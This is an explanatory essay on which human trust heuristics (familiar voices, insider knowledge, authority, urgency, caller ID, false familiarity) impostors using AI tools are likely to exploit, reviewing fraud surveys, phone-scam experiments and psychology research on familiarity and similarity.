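# Which human trust heuristics AI-assisted impostors will exploit first

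## What is a trust heuristic, and how does an impostor use one?

An impostor is someone who gains trust by posing as another person, an institution or an invented persona. In 2025, the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), received more than 1 million reports of impostor fraud, with reported losses of over $3.5 billion, according to its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Both figures are too low because few victims report. A 2021 paper by K. B. Anderson, which the FTC cites, found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Impostors succeed because people decide whom to trust by quick signs, such as a known voice or a detail only an insider would have. AI has made some of these signs easy to forge and has barely changed how hard others are to forge.

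In an invented example, Ruth pays the bills at a building firm. On a Thursday afternoon she gets a call that shows the firm's own switchboard number. The caller sounds like Owen, who runs the firm's school-extension job. He jokes about the late roof steel, names the supplier, and explains that the supplier has changed banks. He says the finance director has approved the new account details and the site office has confirmed them. He also says the payment has to go out by five or the steel will not arrive on Monday. Ruth changes the details and pays, not knowing that the caller is an impostor.

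Ruth used trust heuristics, the quick rules by which people decide to believe someone without checking. A cue is an observable sign that sets off such a rule. In her case, the cues were the number on the screen, the voice and the supplier's name. The pretext is the invented story that makes a request seem normal to the target, here that the supplier had changed banks. Suppliers do change banks, so the story made a request to send money to a new account look routine, though it would have looked strange on its own.

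In *Signals, cues and meaning*, Donath (2011) defines a cue as anything people use to infer a quality they cannot observe, and a signal as a cue that someone sends deliberately. Ruth would normally treat a voice or a caller's number as a by-product of Owen being on the line, not as a claim he is making, so she has no particular reason to doubt it. An impostor exploits this by deliberately faking the cues that the target takes for by-products.

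The call contains a cue for each of seven heuristics.

| Heuristic | The quick rule | The cue in Ruth's call |
|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Someone who knows private or insider details must belong | The late steel and the supplier's name |
| Recognised voice or face | A person who sounds or looks like someone we know is that person | Owen's voice |
| Authority | A request with a senior person or an official body behind it is legitimate | The finance director's approval |
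| Urgency | A deadline this close leaves no time to check | Payment by five |
| Apparent agreement | A claim that several people seem to confirm is true | The director and the site office both accept the new details |
| Liking | Someone this friendly means well | The joke about the steel |
| Trusted channel | A message is genuine because of the number, account or thread it comes from | The switchboard number |

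Many real frauds rely on fewer heuristics. Text messages about unpaid road tolls contributed to a 40% rise in US reports of government impostors in 2025, according to the FTC (2026). The senders used the names of real toll programmes to convey authority, and created urgency by threatening late fees or a suspended vehicle registration for anyone who did not pay at once. Some of the costliest cases that the FTC has recorded start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and the pretext that the customer must move money to protect it.

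### Why believing people is usually sensible

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, suggests that Ruth behaved normally rather than carelessly. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something prompts a doubt. Until then, the possibility of a lie doesn't come to mind. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) gives the example of research confederates, who pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, and Levine describes their accuracy at detecting the deception as "near zero, not 54%".

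The 54% is the average score across hundreds of laboratory studies in which researchers asked people to sort truths from lies, where guessing would give 50%. So people do poorly even when told that some of the statements are false, and without that warning they detect hardly any lies.

This default is useful because most communication is honest most of the time, and Levine reports that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Levine says in *When to believe lies* that assessing every incoming statement would be "an unthinkable burden". In a formula Levine developed with Hee Sun Park, overall accuracy is accuracy on truths times the share of messages that are true, plus accuracy on lies times the share that are lies. Suppose, with made-up figures, that someone accepts 90% of honest messages and catches 20% of lies. That person scores 55% in a laboratory where half the messages are lies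 and just over 89% in an office where one message in a hundred is a lie, but misses four lies in five in both.

More suspicion does not obviously help people detect lies. Experiments by Levine and colleagues found that suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel and colleagues, 2020) found that participants in a distrustful frame of mind rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. Stel and colleagues blamed false beliefs about what gives a liar away, such as averted eyes or fidgeting. Levine doubts the result, arguing that these behaviours carry almost no information in either direction, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. Levine is probably right, since hundreds of earlier results support that view. Both Levine and Stel's team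 accept that distrust makes people worse at recognising honesty, which matters to a firm whose callers are nearly all honest.

The default ends when a trigger, something odd enough to bring deception to mind, makes the listener suspicious. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a 2024 review of research on deception and autism, describes how a strong enough trigger makes the listener set belief aside and scrutinise the message. If the scrutiny turns up too little evidence of deception, the listener returns to belief and judges the message honest. So an impostor does not have to prove anything. The cues in Ruth's call worked mainly because they gave her no reason for suspicion, and the pretext explained the one part that might have seemed odd.

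Triggers do save many people. About four in five people who reported an impostor to the FTC in 2025 had lost no money, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. The share who lose nothing is probably lower among all targets, because people who never notice a fraud can't report it.

Ruth could not have reliably caught the caller by asking a few questions. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear a speaker questioned become more inclined to believe the answers but no better at judging whether they are true. Well-chosen questions can help, but outside the laboratory people discover most lies afterwards, from a confession or contradicting evidence, and very few by watching the speaker. Ruth could have found useful evidence outside the conversation by making a call-back, which means ending the contact and reaching the person through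 a number or channel already known to be theirs. This would have put her through to the real Owen.

### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can call back every caller. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, offers a way to work out where the line falls. The paper models people who pose as members of a group they do not belong to (a minor with a fake driving licence, say) and a target who can pay to investigate them. Checking is worthwhile when the share of impostors among the people who display the cue is greater than

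d / (l × (1 − p))

where d is the cost of a check, l is the loss if an impostor gets through, and p is the chance that an impostor survives the check.

Some rough numbers, again invented, show how much depends on l. Suppose a call-back costs $5 of Ruth's time and catches nine impostors in ten. If a misdirected payment would cost the firm $50,000, she should call back if at least one such request in 9,000 comes from an impostor. If the caller only asks when the site meeting starts, and wrongly trusting them would cost $10, a call-back pays only when more than half of such callers are impostors. The truth default is therefore a sound policy for almost every call Ruth takes but a bad one for requests to redirect money, and she brings the same habits to both. A verification routine is an agreed check that staff carry out every time, however convincing the contact seems, so they don't have to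 decide on the spot whether to check.

### What makes a cue fail

A cue is good evidence only while it is hard to forge. According to Donath, a signal stays reliable if people gain from producing it truthfully and would find it prohibitively hard to produce falsely. Lifting a 200-pound weight is reliable evidence of strength because a weak person cannot do it. A wedding ring is weaker evidence of marriage, since anyone can buy one. A cue can survive some forgery. Birds avoid brightly coloured butterflies because some are poisonous, and this can also protect a few harmless species with the same colours. Once the harmless ones become common, a bird that bites usually gets a good meal, and the colours stop protecting any of them.

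*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured AI doing this to a cue in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where freelancers bid for one-off tasks with a short written proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort, and that effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the work. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted a finished job. The site had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, so software far weaker than that of late 2026 was already enough. These freelancers were not impostors, and the employers had many applications to compare, unlike a person answering the phone.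 Still, tailoring is closely related to a cue that impostors use, personalisation, which means fitting a message to its recipient with facts about that recipient.

A cue can stay useful even when it is easy to imitate. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers cannot also sell their output on the side, one possible outcome is that employers can still tell who is more able, because abler workers submit more. The standard rises, and the ablest work harder than before unless AI is very cheap. This outcome depends on a cue that comes in degrees, such as a job application, which can always be improved. A voice either sounds like Owen's or does not, so the real Owen cannot distinguish himself from a good imitator by sounding more like himself.

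Four things, then, decide which cue fails first:

1. How much people rely on it. An impostor gains nothing from forging a sign that nobody goes by.
2. What forging it used to cost, in money, time, skill and risk. People learned to trust a cue while that cost was in force.
3. What forging it costs now.
4. Whether anyone checks it, be it the target, a colleague, a bank or a phone company.

The second and third belong together because what matters is how much easier a cue has become to fake. Inventing a false deadline has never taken any effort, so AI can't make it easier. Imitating a particular colleague's voice once took a gifted mimic who had heard that colleague speak, but a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, can now replace the mimic. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls this "cost collapse" and counts voice acting, graphic design and video editing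 among the skills that impostors no longer need. Cues are dangerous when they seem harder to fake than they are. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), a paper on fake job offers, similarly describes deceptive signals as ones that look costly to the recipient but cost the sender nothing.

The effect of easier forgery depends on the fourth item. In Fearon's model, when impostors are rare or checking takes a lot of effort, the target never checks and every impostor who tries gets through. Only the difficulty of forgery then limits the number of impostors, so they multiply when it gets easier. Where targets already check some of the time, the share of impostors settles at the level where a check is just worth making. That level depends on the target's effort and losses, not the impostor's, so easier forgery leads to more checking and the share of impostors stays the same.

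That second result depends on targets knowing how common forgery has become, and they may be slow to learn. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. The researchers told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had, some that AI might have, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants who were told that AI had written the email thought much less of the sender, while those told nothing judged the sender almost exactly as if a human had certainly written it. Although 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks, it did not occur to them, unprompted, that the sender might have done the same. The scenarios were hypothetical and no money was at stake, so the study measured impressions, not payments.

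## Which cues did fraud victims rely on before AI?

Before fraudsters used AI, researchers studied which cues people rely on by asking victims what convinced them and by comparing people who paid with people who did not. More rarely, they tried mock frauds on people and counted how many complied.

### What victims say convinced them

*The psychology of scams* (Lea, Fischer and Evans, 2009) is a study of mass-marketed fraud, such as fake lotteries, miracle cures and bogus investments. The three psychologists wrote it for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer regulator, and cite an earlier survey in which the Office interviewed more than 11,200 people. Of those who had fallen for a fraud, 32% blamed the legitimate and professional look of the material, 30% said it had caught them off guard, and 13% said the prospect of a bargain or a prize had excited them.

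Lea, Fischer and Evans then interviewed 25 people who had lost money. Several mentioned good-quality paper, a convincing website, or staff who picked up the phone and answered questions sensibly for months. One investor was used to dealing with London stockbrokers and had not thought that the fraudulent firm would be any different. Others had believed testimonials from satisfied customers or had hurried to meet a deadline. One said, "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it."

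The researchers also ran 583 fraudulent letters, emails and web pages through software that counted words and grouped them by theme. Words suggesting a trustworthy or official sender appeared in 97% of the documents, as did words suggesting a deadline or a rare chance. The fraudsters were evidently using the cues that victims named. Lea and colleagues admit, though, that this may be because fraudsters know what works or because victims simply mention whatever the material contained.

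A mailing experiment gives a reason to distrust victims' accounts. Lea and colleagues posted 10,000 mock prize offers in eight versions, which varied the size of the prize, the official markings and the emotional wording. Half the recipients first saw a letter explaining that the mailing was research, while the other half first saw what looked like a real offer and found the explanation only if they opened it. Both groups then rated how likely they would be to respond to such an offer. A bigger prize raised the ratings among people who knew from the start that it was research. Among those who first saw an apparently real offer, prize size made no overall difference, but official markings and emotional wording did, with the highest ratings when an offer had both or neither. Only about one recipient in ten replied, and nobody stood to lose money. Still, people considering the offer calmly seem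 to have misjudged which features would tempt them, and victims looking back may do the same. Victims are also unlikely to mention a cue they never consciously noticed, such as a familiar area code.

*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) is based on watching people rather than asking them. Stajano is a computer-security researcher, and Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that replicated common British frauds on unsuspecting members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and gave the money back. They drew seven principles from several hundred such frauds. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2011, lists them as distraction, obedience to authority, following the crowd, the victim's own dishonesty, kindness, need or greed, and time pressure.

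Some of the cues that worked on the programme were very easy to fake. A fluorescent jacket and a confident manner persuaded a driver to hand over the keys of a luxury car. In another episode, a presenter posing as a police officer gave a barman a pen that supposedly detected forged banknotes. It was an ordinary green marker. When an accomplice later brought in forged notes, the barman carefully checked them with the impostor's pen and accepted them.

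Stajano and Wilson observe that people are fairly good at recognising those they already know, by face, voice or shared memories, but poor at establishing who a stranger is. That would explain why people trust a jacket or a letterhead so much. However, their evidence consists of televised examples, and producers prefer frauds that succeed. When one woman at a fake recruitment agency refused to write down anything that an identity thief could use, the producer cut her from the episode over Wilson's protests.

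### What separates people who pay from people who do not

Victims may mention cues that were just as obvious to people who kept their money, so comparing the two groups is more informative. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Exposed to Scams*, a study for the FINRA Foundation, a US investor-education charity, with the Better Business Bureau's research institute and the Stanford Center on Longevity. They surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a fraud to the Bureau. Of these, 47% had refused to engage, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had engaged and lost money.

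Among respondents who engaged, those who lost money agreed more strongly that the other party had seemed official, was nice and seemed to know personal details about them. They also reported more time pressure, more intimidation and more worry about missing an opportunity. These answers cover authority, urgency, liking and shared knowledge, but people gave them after learning the outcome. Someone who has lost $600, the median loss in the survey, has a motive to remember the impostor as convincing.

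The groups also differed in ways that have nothing to do with the impostor's cues. Those who lost money:

- were lonelier, and less likely to have had anyone to discuss the offer with;
- had lower incomes, and 38% of them doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency, against 20% of the others;
- answered 2.7 of five questions on personal finance correctly, against 3.3 for people who refused to engage;
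- had seldom heard of the fraud beforehand. Of the people who had heard of it, 9% lost money, against 34% of those who had not.

Some of this may be an effect of fraud rather than a cause, since losing money to fraud also leaves people short of it. The last difference is the largest and fits truth-default theory well, because someone who recognises a fraud already has a reason to stop believing. People who engaged and then escaped cited a feeling that something was not right far more often than any other explanation. Few had done research, with 26% having looked into the offer and 16% into the person making it.

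Only 3% of people who reported a bogus tax demand had lost money, compared with 32% for fake technical support and 47% for online purchases. Part of that gap probably arises because people who hang up on a fake tax collector know someone tried to defraud them and may report it, while people who scroll past a dishonest shop have nothing to report. DeLiema and colleagues invited more than 90,000 people who had filed reports, but fewer than 2% took part, and the survey could not reach victims who never reported the fraud or never realised it had happened.

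### Are victims mostly old or gullible?

Fraudsters target older people more often, but the data do not show that older people fall for more scams. In the Office of Fair Trading's survey, 49% of the people fraudsters had approached were 55 or over, while actual victims were spread across the age groups. This survey is the best evidence on this point because its researchers looked for victims instead of waiting for complaints. The presentation *Vulnerability to financial scams* (2020) reports a similar pattern in 2019 FTC data on US complaints, with adults of 60 and over more likely than younger adults to report an attempt and less likely to report a loss. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, people who lost money were two or three years younger on average than those who refused to engage.

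In the UK survey, victims aged 55 and over tended to lose nearly twice as much per fraud as younger ones, and losses were also larger among older adults in the FTC data. These larger losses may only mean that older victims had more money in their accounts.

The idea that age itself makes people vulnerable to fraud has some support, but victim surveys can't establish it. Lea and colleagues note that almost all earlier authors considered the elderly especially vulnerable, and they cite surveys from the 1990s in which 56% of telemarketing-fraud victims were over 50. That figure doesn't show how often people of a given age give in when targeted. If fraudsters mostly called older people, most victims would be older even if older people were no easier to fool.

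"Gullible" is also a poor description of fraud victims. In Lea and colleagues' questionnaires, victims said they had put more thought into the offer than non-victims, many of whom had presumably thrown it away at a glance. Victims often knew more than average about the subject, such as shares or horse racing, and this knowledge made them overconfident. DeLiema and colleagues found lower financial knowledge among victims in general, but cite two earlier studies in which investment fraud victims scored higher than other people.

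A minority of people do seem unusually easy to persuade. About one UK adult in 15 fell for a mass-marketed fraud each year, but a previous victim had a 30% chance of falling for another within 12 months. Lea and colleagues put this group at 10–20% of the population and say that its members may have successful careers and are not necessarily poor decision-makers in general. Even so, 36% of people in the US and Canadian survey who had lost money called fraud victims gullible. That sort of shame probably keeps some victims from reporting, which makes reported cases a less reliable guide to unreported ones.

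### Does the caller's number matter?

Phones encourage people to use the trusted-channel heuristic because they match incoming numbers to the owner's contacts and display a name. An impostor can exploit this by spoofing, or making a false number appear, so that the target's phone displays the name of someone they trust. Stajano and Wilson give the example of a woman who receives a text asking her to hand the car keys to a mechanic. The forged number is her husband's, so her phone shows the message under his name, and she has no reason to check further.

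Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, tried to measure what makes a fraudulent call work. Over one working week in March 2017, they called 3,000 work phones of Arizona State University staff and faculty without warning. An automatic dialler played each of ten recorded messages to 300 phones. Anyone who pressed a key to continue was asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. For safety, the researchers recorded whether people typed anything, but not what they typed.

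Most of the calls reached voicemail. Of the 3,000 recipients, 256 pressed the key to continue and 148 typed at least one digit. Thirty-seven of those 148 later said they had not believed the call, and some people admitted entering false digits. Tu and colleagues counted the other 111, or 3.7% of the phones, as "possibly tricked". The ten messages allowed seven comparisons.

| What varied | Lower share tricked | Higher share tricked | Clearly more than chance? |
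|---|---|---|---|
| Who the caller claimed to be | US tax authority, 0.5% | Office inside the university, 6.5% | Yes |
| Area code | Washington, DC, 0.7% | Toll-free, 4.0% | Barely |
| Gender of the voice | Male, 0.7% | Female, 3.3% | No |
| Name on the screen | None, 7.0% | Name of a university office, 10.3% | No |
| Type of voice | Synthetic, 0.7% | Human recording, 2.0% | No |
| Accent | Indian, 1.0% | American, 2.0% | No |
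| Motive | Reward, 3.2% | Fear, 3.8% | No |

The paper's abstract names spoofed caller ID as the key factor, with a significant effect, but the results don't support this. Calls that displayed an office's name tricked 31 people, compared with 21 for calls that didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. The name may still have an effect, because an experiment with 300 phones in each group would probably miss a real effect of that size. The evidence for the area code is slightly better, but it looks stronger than it is because the researchers chose to test the toll-free number against the Washington one after seeing that this pair had the widest gap of the three codes they tried.

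For legal and ethical reasons, Tu and colleagues also did not test the most worrying kind of spoofing, which imitates the number of someone the target knows. Instead, they had the university's telephone office create a new directory entry with an official-sounding name. That is a much weaker cue than a husband's name on a text message or the switchboard number that Ruth saw.

People's later explanations suggest that they do judge a call by its channel, though unreliably. Three said they believed the call partly because they thought it came from a university number, and three others said they disbelieved it because it did not. None of the numbers belonged to the university, and each appeared with the prefix that the university's phones add to outside calls. Two more people trusted the call because it reached them on their work phone, although outsiders could call that phone too.

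The recipients returned 112 of the calls using the number that had called them, and got the same recording. This was not an independent check, because the caller had supplied the number, but ringing back feels like one.

### Why the pretext mattered more

Who the caller claimed to be had the only large effect in the experiment. Calls claiming to come from the tax authority possibly tricked 3 people in 600, while calls claiming to come from an office inside the university, with news about pay or a bonus, possibly tricked 39 in 600. The two sets of calls also used different area codes, but that cannot explain most of the gap, because among calls from local numbers, the tax message tricked 2% of recipients and the payroll message tricked 7%.

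The tax calls mostly failed because people had heard of them. Recipients told the researchers that the tax authority would never make such a call, and the 3% loss rate for bogus tax demands in the US and Canadian survey is consistent with this. A well-known pretext makes people suspicious even when the caller invokes a powerful authority. People had not heard of the university calls, which sounded like ordinary administration. One call mentioned the next payday, which sounded like inside knowledge but was on a public web page.

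The calls could succeed without a good voice. All three university messages used 2017 speech synthesis and did not try to sound like a particular person, but they still tricked between 6% and 10% of recipients. Nobody tested a cloned voice calling from a number the target trusts.

Live callers, unlike recordings, can react to the person listening. In *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson had live callers try to scam 186 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. The students were 19 on average, received a $15 gift card, and knew that a fraudulent call would come within three months. The callers used 27 scripts. Each script combined a pretext (the registrar, the IT office or campus parking), an opening that usually either alarmed the student or asked for help, and a request for one piece of personal information. Of the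 186 students, 58 (31%) gave the information.

That figure sounds far worse than Tu and colleagues' 3.7%, but the two are not comparable. The 31% leaves out people who never picked up the phone, and it counts harmless disclosures. Fifty of the 58 students gave an email or postal address. What the caller asked for made an enormous difference:

| Information requested | Students who gave it |
|---|---|
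| Email address | 33 of 44 |
| Postal address | 17 of 33 |
| Computer's IP address | 4 of 18 |
| Licence plate number | 3 of 16 |
| Social Security number | 1 of 58 |
| Driver's licence number | 0 of 17 |

The students seem to have judged the request more than the caller. They had learned that a Social Security number is a secret and protected it from everyone. That habit would not have helped Ruth, since a supplier's new bank details are not a secret she has to keep.

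Harris and colleagues also conclude that a pretext works better when it fits the target, but the study's design cannot really support this. The registrar's calls succeeded 44% of the time, the IT office's 35%, and the parking office's 6%. Only 62% of the students who got a parking call had the use of a car. In a statistical model that adjusts for the information requested, the registrar and IT pretexts had three to four times the parking pretext's odds of success. However, the parking callers never asked for an email or postal address, and the only request they shared with the other callers was for the Social Security number, which only one student gave. The students may have balked at the parking story or at the request, and the data cannot separate the two. The model also omits the callers' opening lines, so it cannot show whether alarm works better than a plea for help.

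Time since the warning made no measurable difference, with 30% complying after one to two months and 32% after two to three months. The study had no unwarned group, so it cannot show how much the warning helped. Suspicion did not always last. One student asked the caller to explain again why the IT office needed an IP address, then gave the address.

### The cues with the most support

The cue with the strongest evidence is a caller's apparent place inside the target's own institution, combined with a request that looks routine there. This combination produced the only large effect in Tu and colleagues' randomised experiment on people who had no warning, although all of them were university employees at their desks. Such a call draws on both authority and shared knowledge, and the experiment's design cannot show which mattered more.

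The next cue is an official appearance. Victims name it, and people who lost money rated it higher than those who escaped, but in the mailing experiment its effect depended on the rest of the offer. The evidence for the trusted channel is mainly self-reported, since neither telephone study imitated a number that the target knew. The same is true of deadlines, because all ten of Tu and colleagues' messages demanded immediate action, which left no unhurried call for comparison. The evidence for apparent agreement is little more than a few interviews about testimonials and some televised examples of accomplices.

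A recognised voice is the least studied cue, probably because impostors could rarely produce one. The closest evidence is an older experiment by Aburrous and colleagues, which Tu and colleagues describe. Female colleagues whom the targets already knew contacted 50 employees and tried to get their personal online-banking usernames and passwords. They succeeded with 32% of the employees. Those details are at least as sensitive as the Social Security number that all but one of the Irvine students refused to give a stranger.

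## Why can a stranger feel familiar?

The employees actually knew the colleagues who obtained those banking passwords, which gave the colleagues an advantage over a stranger. A stranger can sometimes gain a little of that advantage through false familiarity, a feeling of knowing someone or something without real acquaintance. Psychologists have produced this feeling by exposing people to a name or a claim beforehand. They have also made strangers more persuasive by giving them something in common with the listener, such as a birthday or a similar voice.

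### A name seen twice

Suppose Ruth skims the newsletter of the business park where she works. One item mentions Dana Whitlock, who organises a car-sharing scheme. Two days later Ruth walks past the same name on a noticeboard. The following week the real Dana emails Ruth with an honest request to fill in a ten-minute survey about parking. Ruth has forgotten the newsletter and the noticeboard, but the name looks familiar. She assumes they have met, and fills in a survey she would normally have deleted.

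Ruth can make this mistake because a person can recognise a name through either of two processes, which usually happen together. Familiarity is the feeling of having come across something before, and recollection is remembering where and when. People notice the difference mainly when recollection fails, as when a face on the bus is familiar but they can't place it.

In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) separated the feeling that a name is familiar from the memory of having read it. Canadian psychology students read a list of names aloud, some of them while also listening for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits. They then judged which names in a longer list belonged to famous people. A single reading of an obscure name, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, raised the chance that a student would call it famous from about 13% to 25%. Distraction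 lowered students' recognition of the names they had read from 65% to 43%, but it did not make them less likely to mistake those obscure names for famous ones.

In two further experiments, every name on the first list was obscure, and the researchers told the students so. Anyone who remembered reading a name there knew it was not famous. The table shows the share of obscure names that students wrongly called famous.

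| Students' attention | Names they had not read | Names they had read |
|---|---|---|
| Full while reading the names | 31% | 19% |
| Divided while reading the names | 17% | 27% |
| Full while judging fame | 18% | 13% |
| Divided while judging fame | 14% | 28% |

Students who paid full attention were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it, because they remembered the list and ruled the name out. Distracted students were more likely to call it famous, whether they were distracted while reading or while judging. Jacoby and colleagues estimated that when students failed to recognise a name, having read it made them 20 percentage points more likely to call it famous, with or without full attention. So full attention helped students remember the list and overrule the feeling of familiarity, without weakening the feeling itself.

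General caution did little to make up for not remembering having read the names. Students who had read them while distracted became more reluctant to call any name famous, including those of people who really were, but they still mistook names they had read for famous ones.

Waiting has much the same effect as distraction. In a companion paper, *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby and other colleagues found that students who judged the names straight away tended to reject those they had just read. A day later, students called those names famous more often than they did obscure names they had never seen. Jacoby and colleagues compare this to the "sleeper effect" in persuasion research, where people at first discount a message from an unreliable source but are influenced by it once they forget who sent it.

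People interpret the feeling of familiarity partly according to what they expect. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji adapted the procedure, with a gap of one or two days, and found that participants called familiar men's names famous more readily than familiar women's names. By the same logic, a vaguely familiar name in a work email might suggest a colleague or supplier, though these experiments did not test that.

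The set-up did favour mistakes, because the researchers told students that they would not have to say what anyone was famous for, which encouraged them to go by feeling. Ruth, by contrast, could ask herself where she knew Dana from. In the experiment that distracted students during the fame test, the researchers also excluded more than a third of the distracted group for neglecting the digits. The excluded students avoided mistaking familiar names for famous ones about as well as undistracted students did.

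### Why familiar things seem likeable and true

Earlier exposure also affects what people like and what they believe. In 1968 the social psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some up to 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it, although they had learned nothing about it. Zajonc called this the mere-exposure effect. In a 1980 experiment with William Kunst-Wilson, he showed people irregular shapes for a thousandth of a second each. When later shown pairs of shapes, people could not tell which one they had seen before, but they preferred it about 60% of the time.

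The illusory truth effect is a similar tendency to believe repeated statements. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino discovered it in 1977 by having students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that came up in every session, whether or not they were true.

The usual explanation for all three effects is that people misinterpret how easily they process something. A name, a shape or a claim is easier to process the second time. Jacoby and colleagues found that students correctly called a famous name famous about a tenth of a second sooner if they had recently read it. People notice the ease but not its cause, so they take it for fame when deciding whether a name is famous, for liking when rating a shape, and for truth when judging a statement. Zajonc disagreed about liking, which he thought exposure produced directly,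 without any inference. On either account, an exposure that Ruth can't remember could still sway her.

Ruth's reaction to the email can then be broken into steps:

1. She sees the name twice while thinking about something else.
2. Within a few days she forgets where she saw it.
3. The name is still slightly easier to read than a new one, so it feels known.
4. She looks for a reason and settles on the likeliest one, that she and Dana have met.
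5. She treats the email as a request from an acquaintance.

The fame experiments support the first three steps well. The fourth is a reasonable extension, from "this person must be famous" to "I must have met this person". The fifth is the least certain, because the students only pressed a key marked "famous" or "nonfamous" and never had to do anything for the people on the list.

### Strangers with something in common

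For *What a Coincidence!* (2004), the psychologist Jerry Burger and colleagues invited women to what was supposedly a study of astrology and personality. A member of the research team posed as another participant, glanced at the woman's date of birth on a form, and either claimed to share it or gave a different date. Afterwards, in the corridor, she asked the woman to read her eight-page essay and write comments on it. About 62% of the women who thought they shared her birthday agreed, compared with 34% of the others.

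That is a large effect for a coincidence, and it may be inflated. The accomplice knew which women she had claimed to share a birthday with, so she may have asked them more warmly without meaning to. In another of the team's experiments, the shared trait was a type of fingerprint. Most participants helped when the researchers called the type very rare. Only about half helped when the researchers called it common, which was not clearly more than with no shared trait.

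*The Name-Letter-Effect in Groups* traces the usual explanation to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who proposed that a chance similarity creates a "unit relation", a sense that two people belong together, and that this makes them like each other. This explanation does not depend on ease of processing. Such a similarity would be very easy for an impostor to fake, since Burger's accomplice only had to read a form and lie.

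A direct replication of the birthday experiment is hard to find, and effects of this kind often shrink when other researchers repeat them. The closest large test, described in Munz (2018), involved surnames and real money. DonorsChoose, a US charity site where teachers ask for help with classroom projects, emailed 30,297 potential donors on behalf of particular teachers. Only some of the donors shared their teacher's surname. The matches were genuine, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

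| Result | Different surname | Same surname |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Clicked the link | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Donated | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Average donation per recipient | $0.09 | $0.20 |

The differences are too large to attribute to chance, and they remained after Munz adjusted for ethnicity, which people with the same surname often share. However, the last two rows are based on only a few dozen donors. The published version, *Name Similarity Encourages Generosity*, suggests that a shared name may both catch attention and make the other person seem closer. Attention alone could explain why more people opened the email. A full match did not generally have a stronger effect when the surname was uncommon, which fits poorly with the idea from the fingerprint experiment that only rare similarities matter.

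Several papers made a bolder claim that has not held up well, that people disproportionately choose spouses, homes and occupations with names like their own. Simonsohn (2011), in *Spurious?*, found the same patterns but argued that they mostly had other causes, such as certain names being popular in particular generations and ethnic groups. That criticism does not apply to the DonorsChoose experiment, which assigned donors to teachers at random.

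### Do people trust voices like their own?

In *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025) recorded German volunteers and used speaker-recognition software to measure how similar each volunteer's voice was to the voices of 100 strangers of the same gender. The volunteers then heard up to five seconds of each stranger's speech and rated how likeable and trustworthy the person sounded.

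The 93 volunteers in the final analysis tended to give higher ratings to voices closer to their own, but the effect was small. The typical correlation was 0.15 for liking and 0.16 for trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those figures suggests that similarity accounted for about 2% of the variation in a typical listener's ratings. The paper's figure of 19% greatly overstates the effect of similarity because the statistical model behind it also includes differences between listeners, such as some people rating everyone highly.

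Listeners may not know that similarity is influencing them. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the software's measure of similarity correlated at only 0.11 with people's own judgements of how much a voice resembled theirs.

The strangers in these recordings were real people, not voice clones. The software dates from 2021, but its age matters less than it would in a test of synthetic speech because it only measured likeness. A current voice clone could sound much more like the listener than a stranger usually does. Jaggy and colleagues found that the effect grew steeper towards the similar end of their range, so a deliberately matched voice might have more influence than their average suggests.

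Research on persuasion has produced similar findings. A team led by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor, studied timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026), the team began with *Shark Tank*, a US television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and found that entrepreneurs did better when they sounded more like the investor. In four experiments with advertisements, listeners also trusted voices more when they resembled their own.

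The television results are weaker evidence than the experiments because people who sound alike may also share a background. The team's analysis of more than 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, has the same problem. In that analysis, speakers with more average voices raised more money, but Jaggy and colleagues found that average voices were no more likeable and hardly more trustworthy than unusual ones. The benefit of sounding like the listener therefore has better support than the benefit of sounding average.

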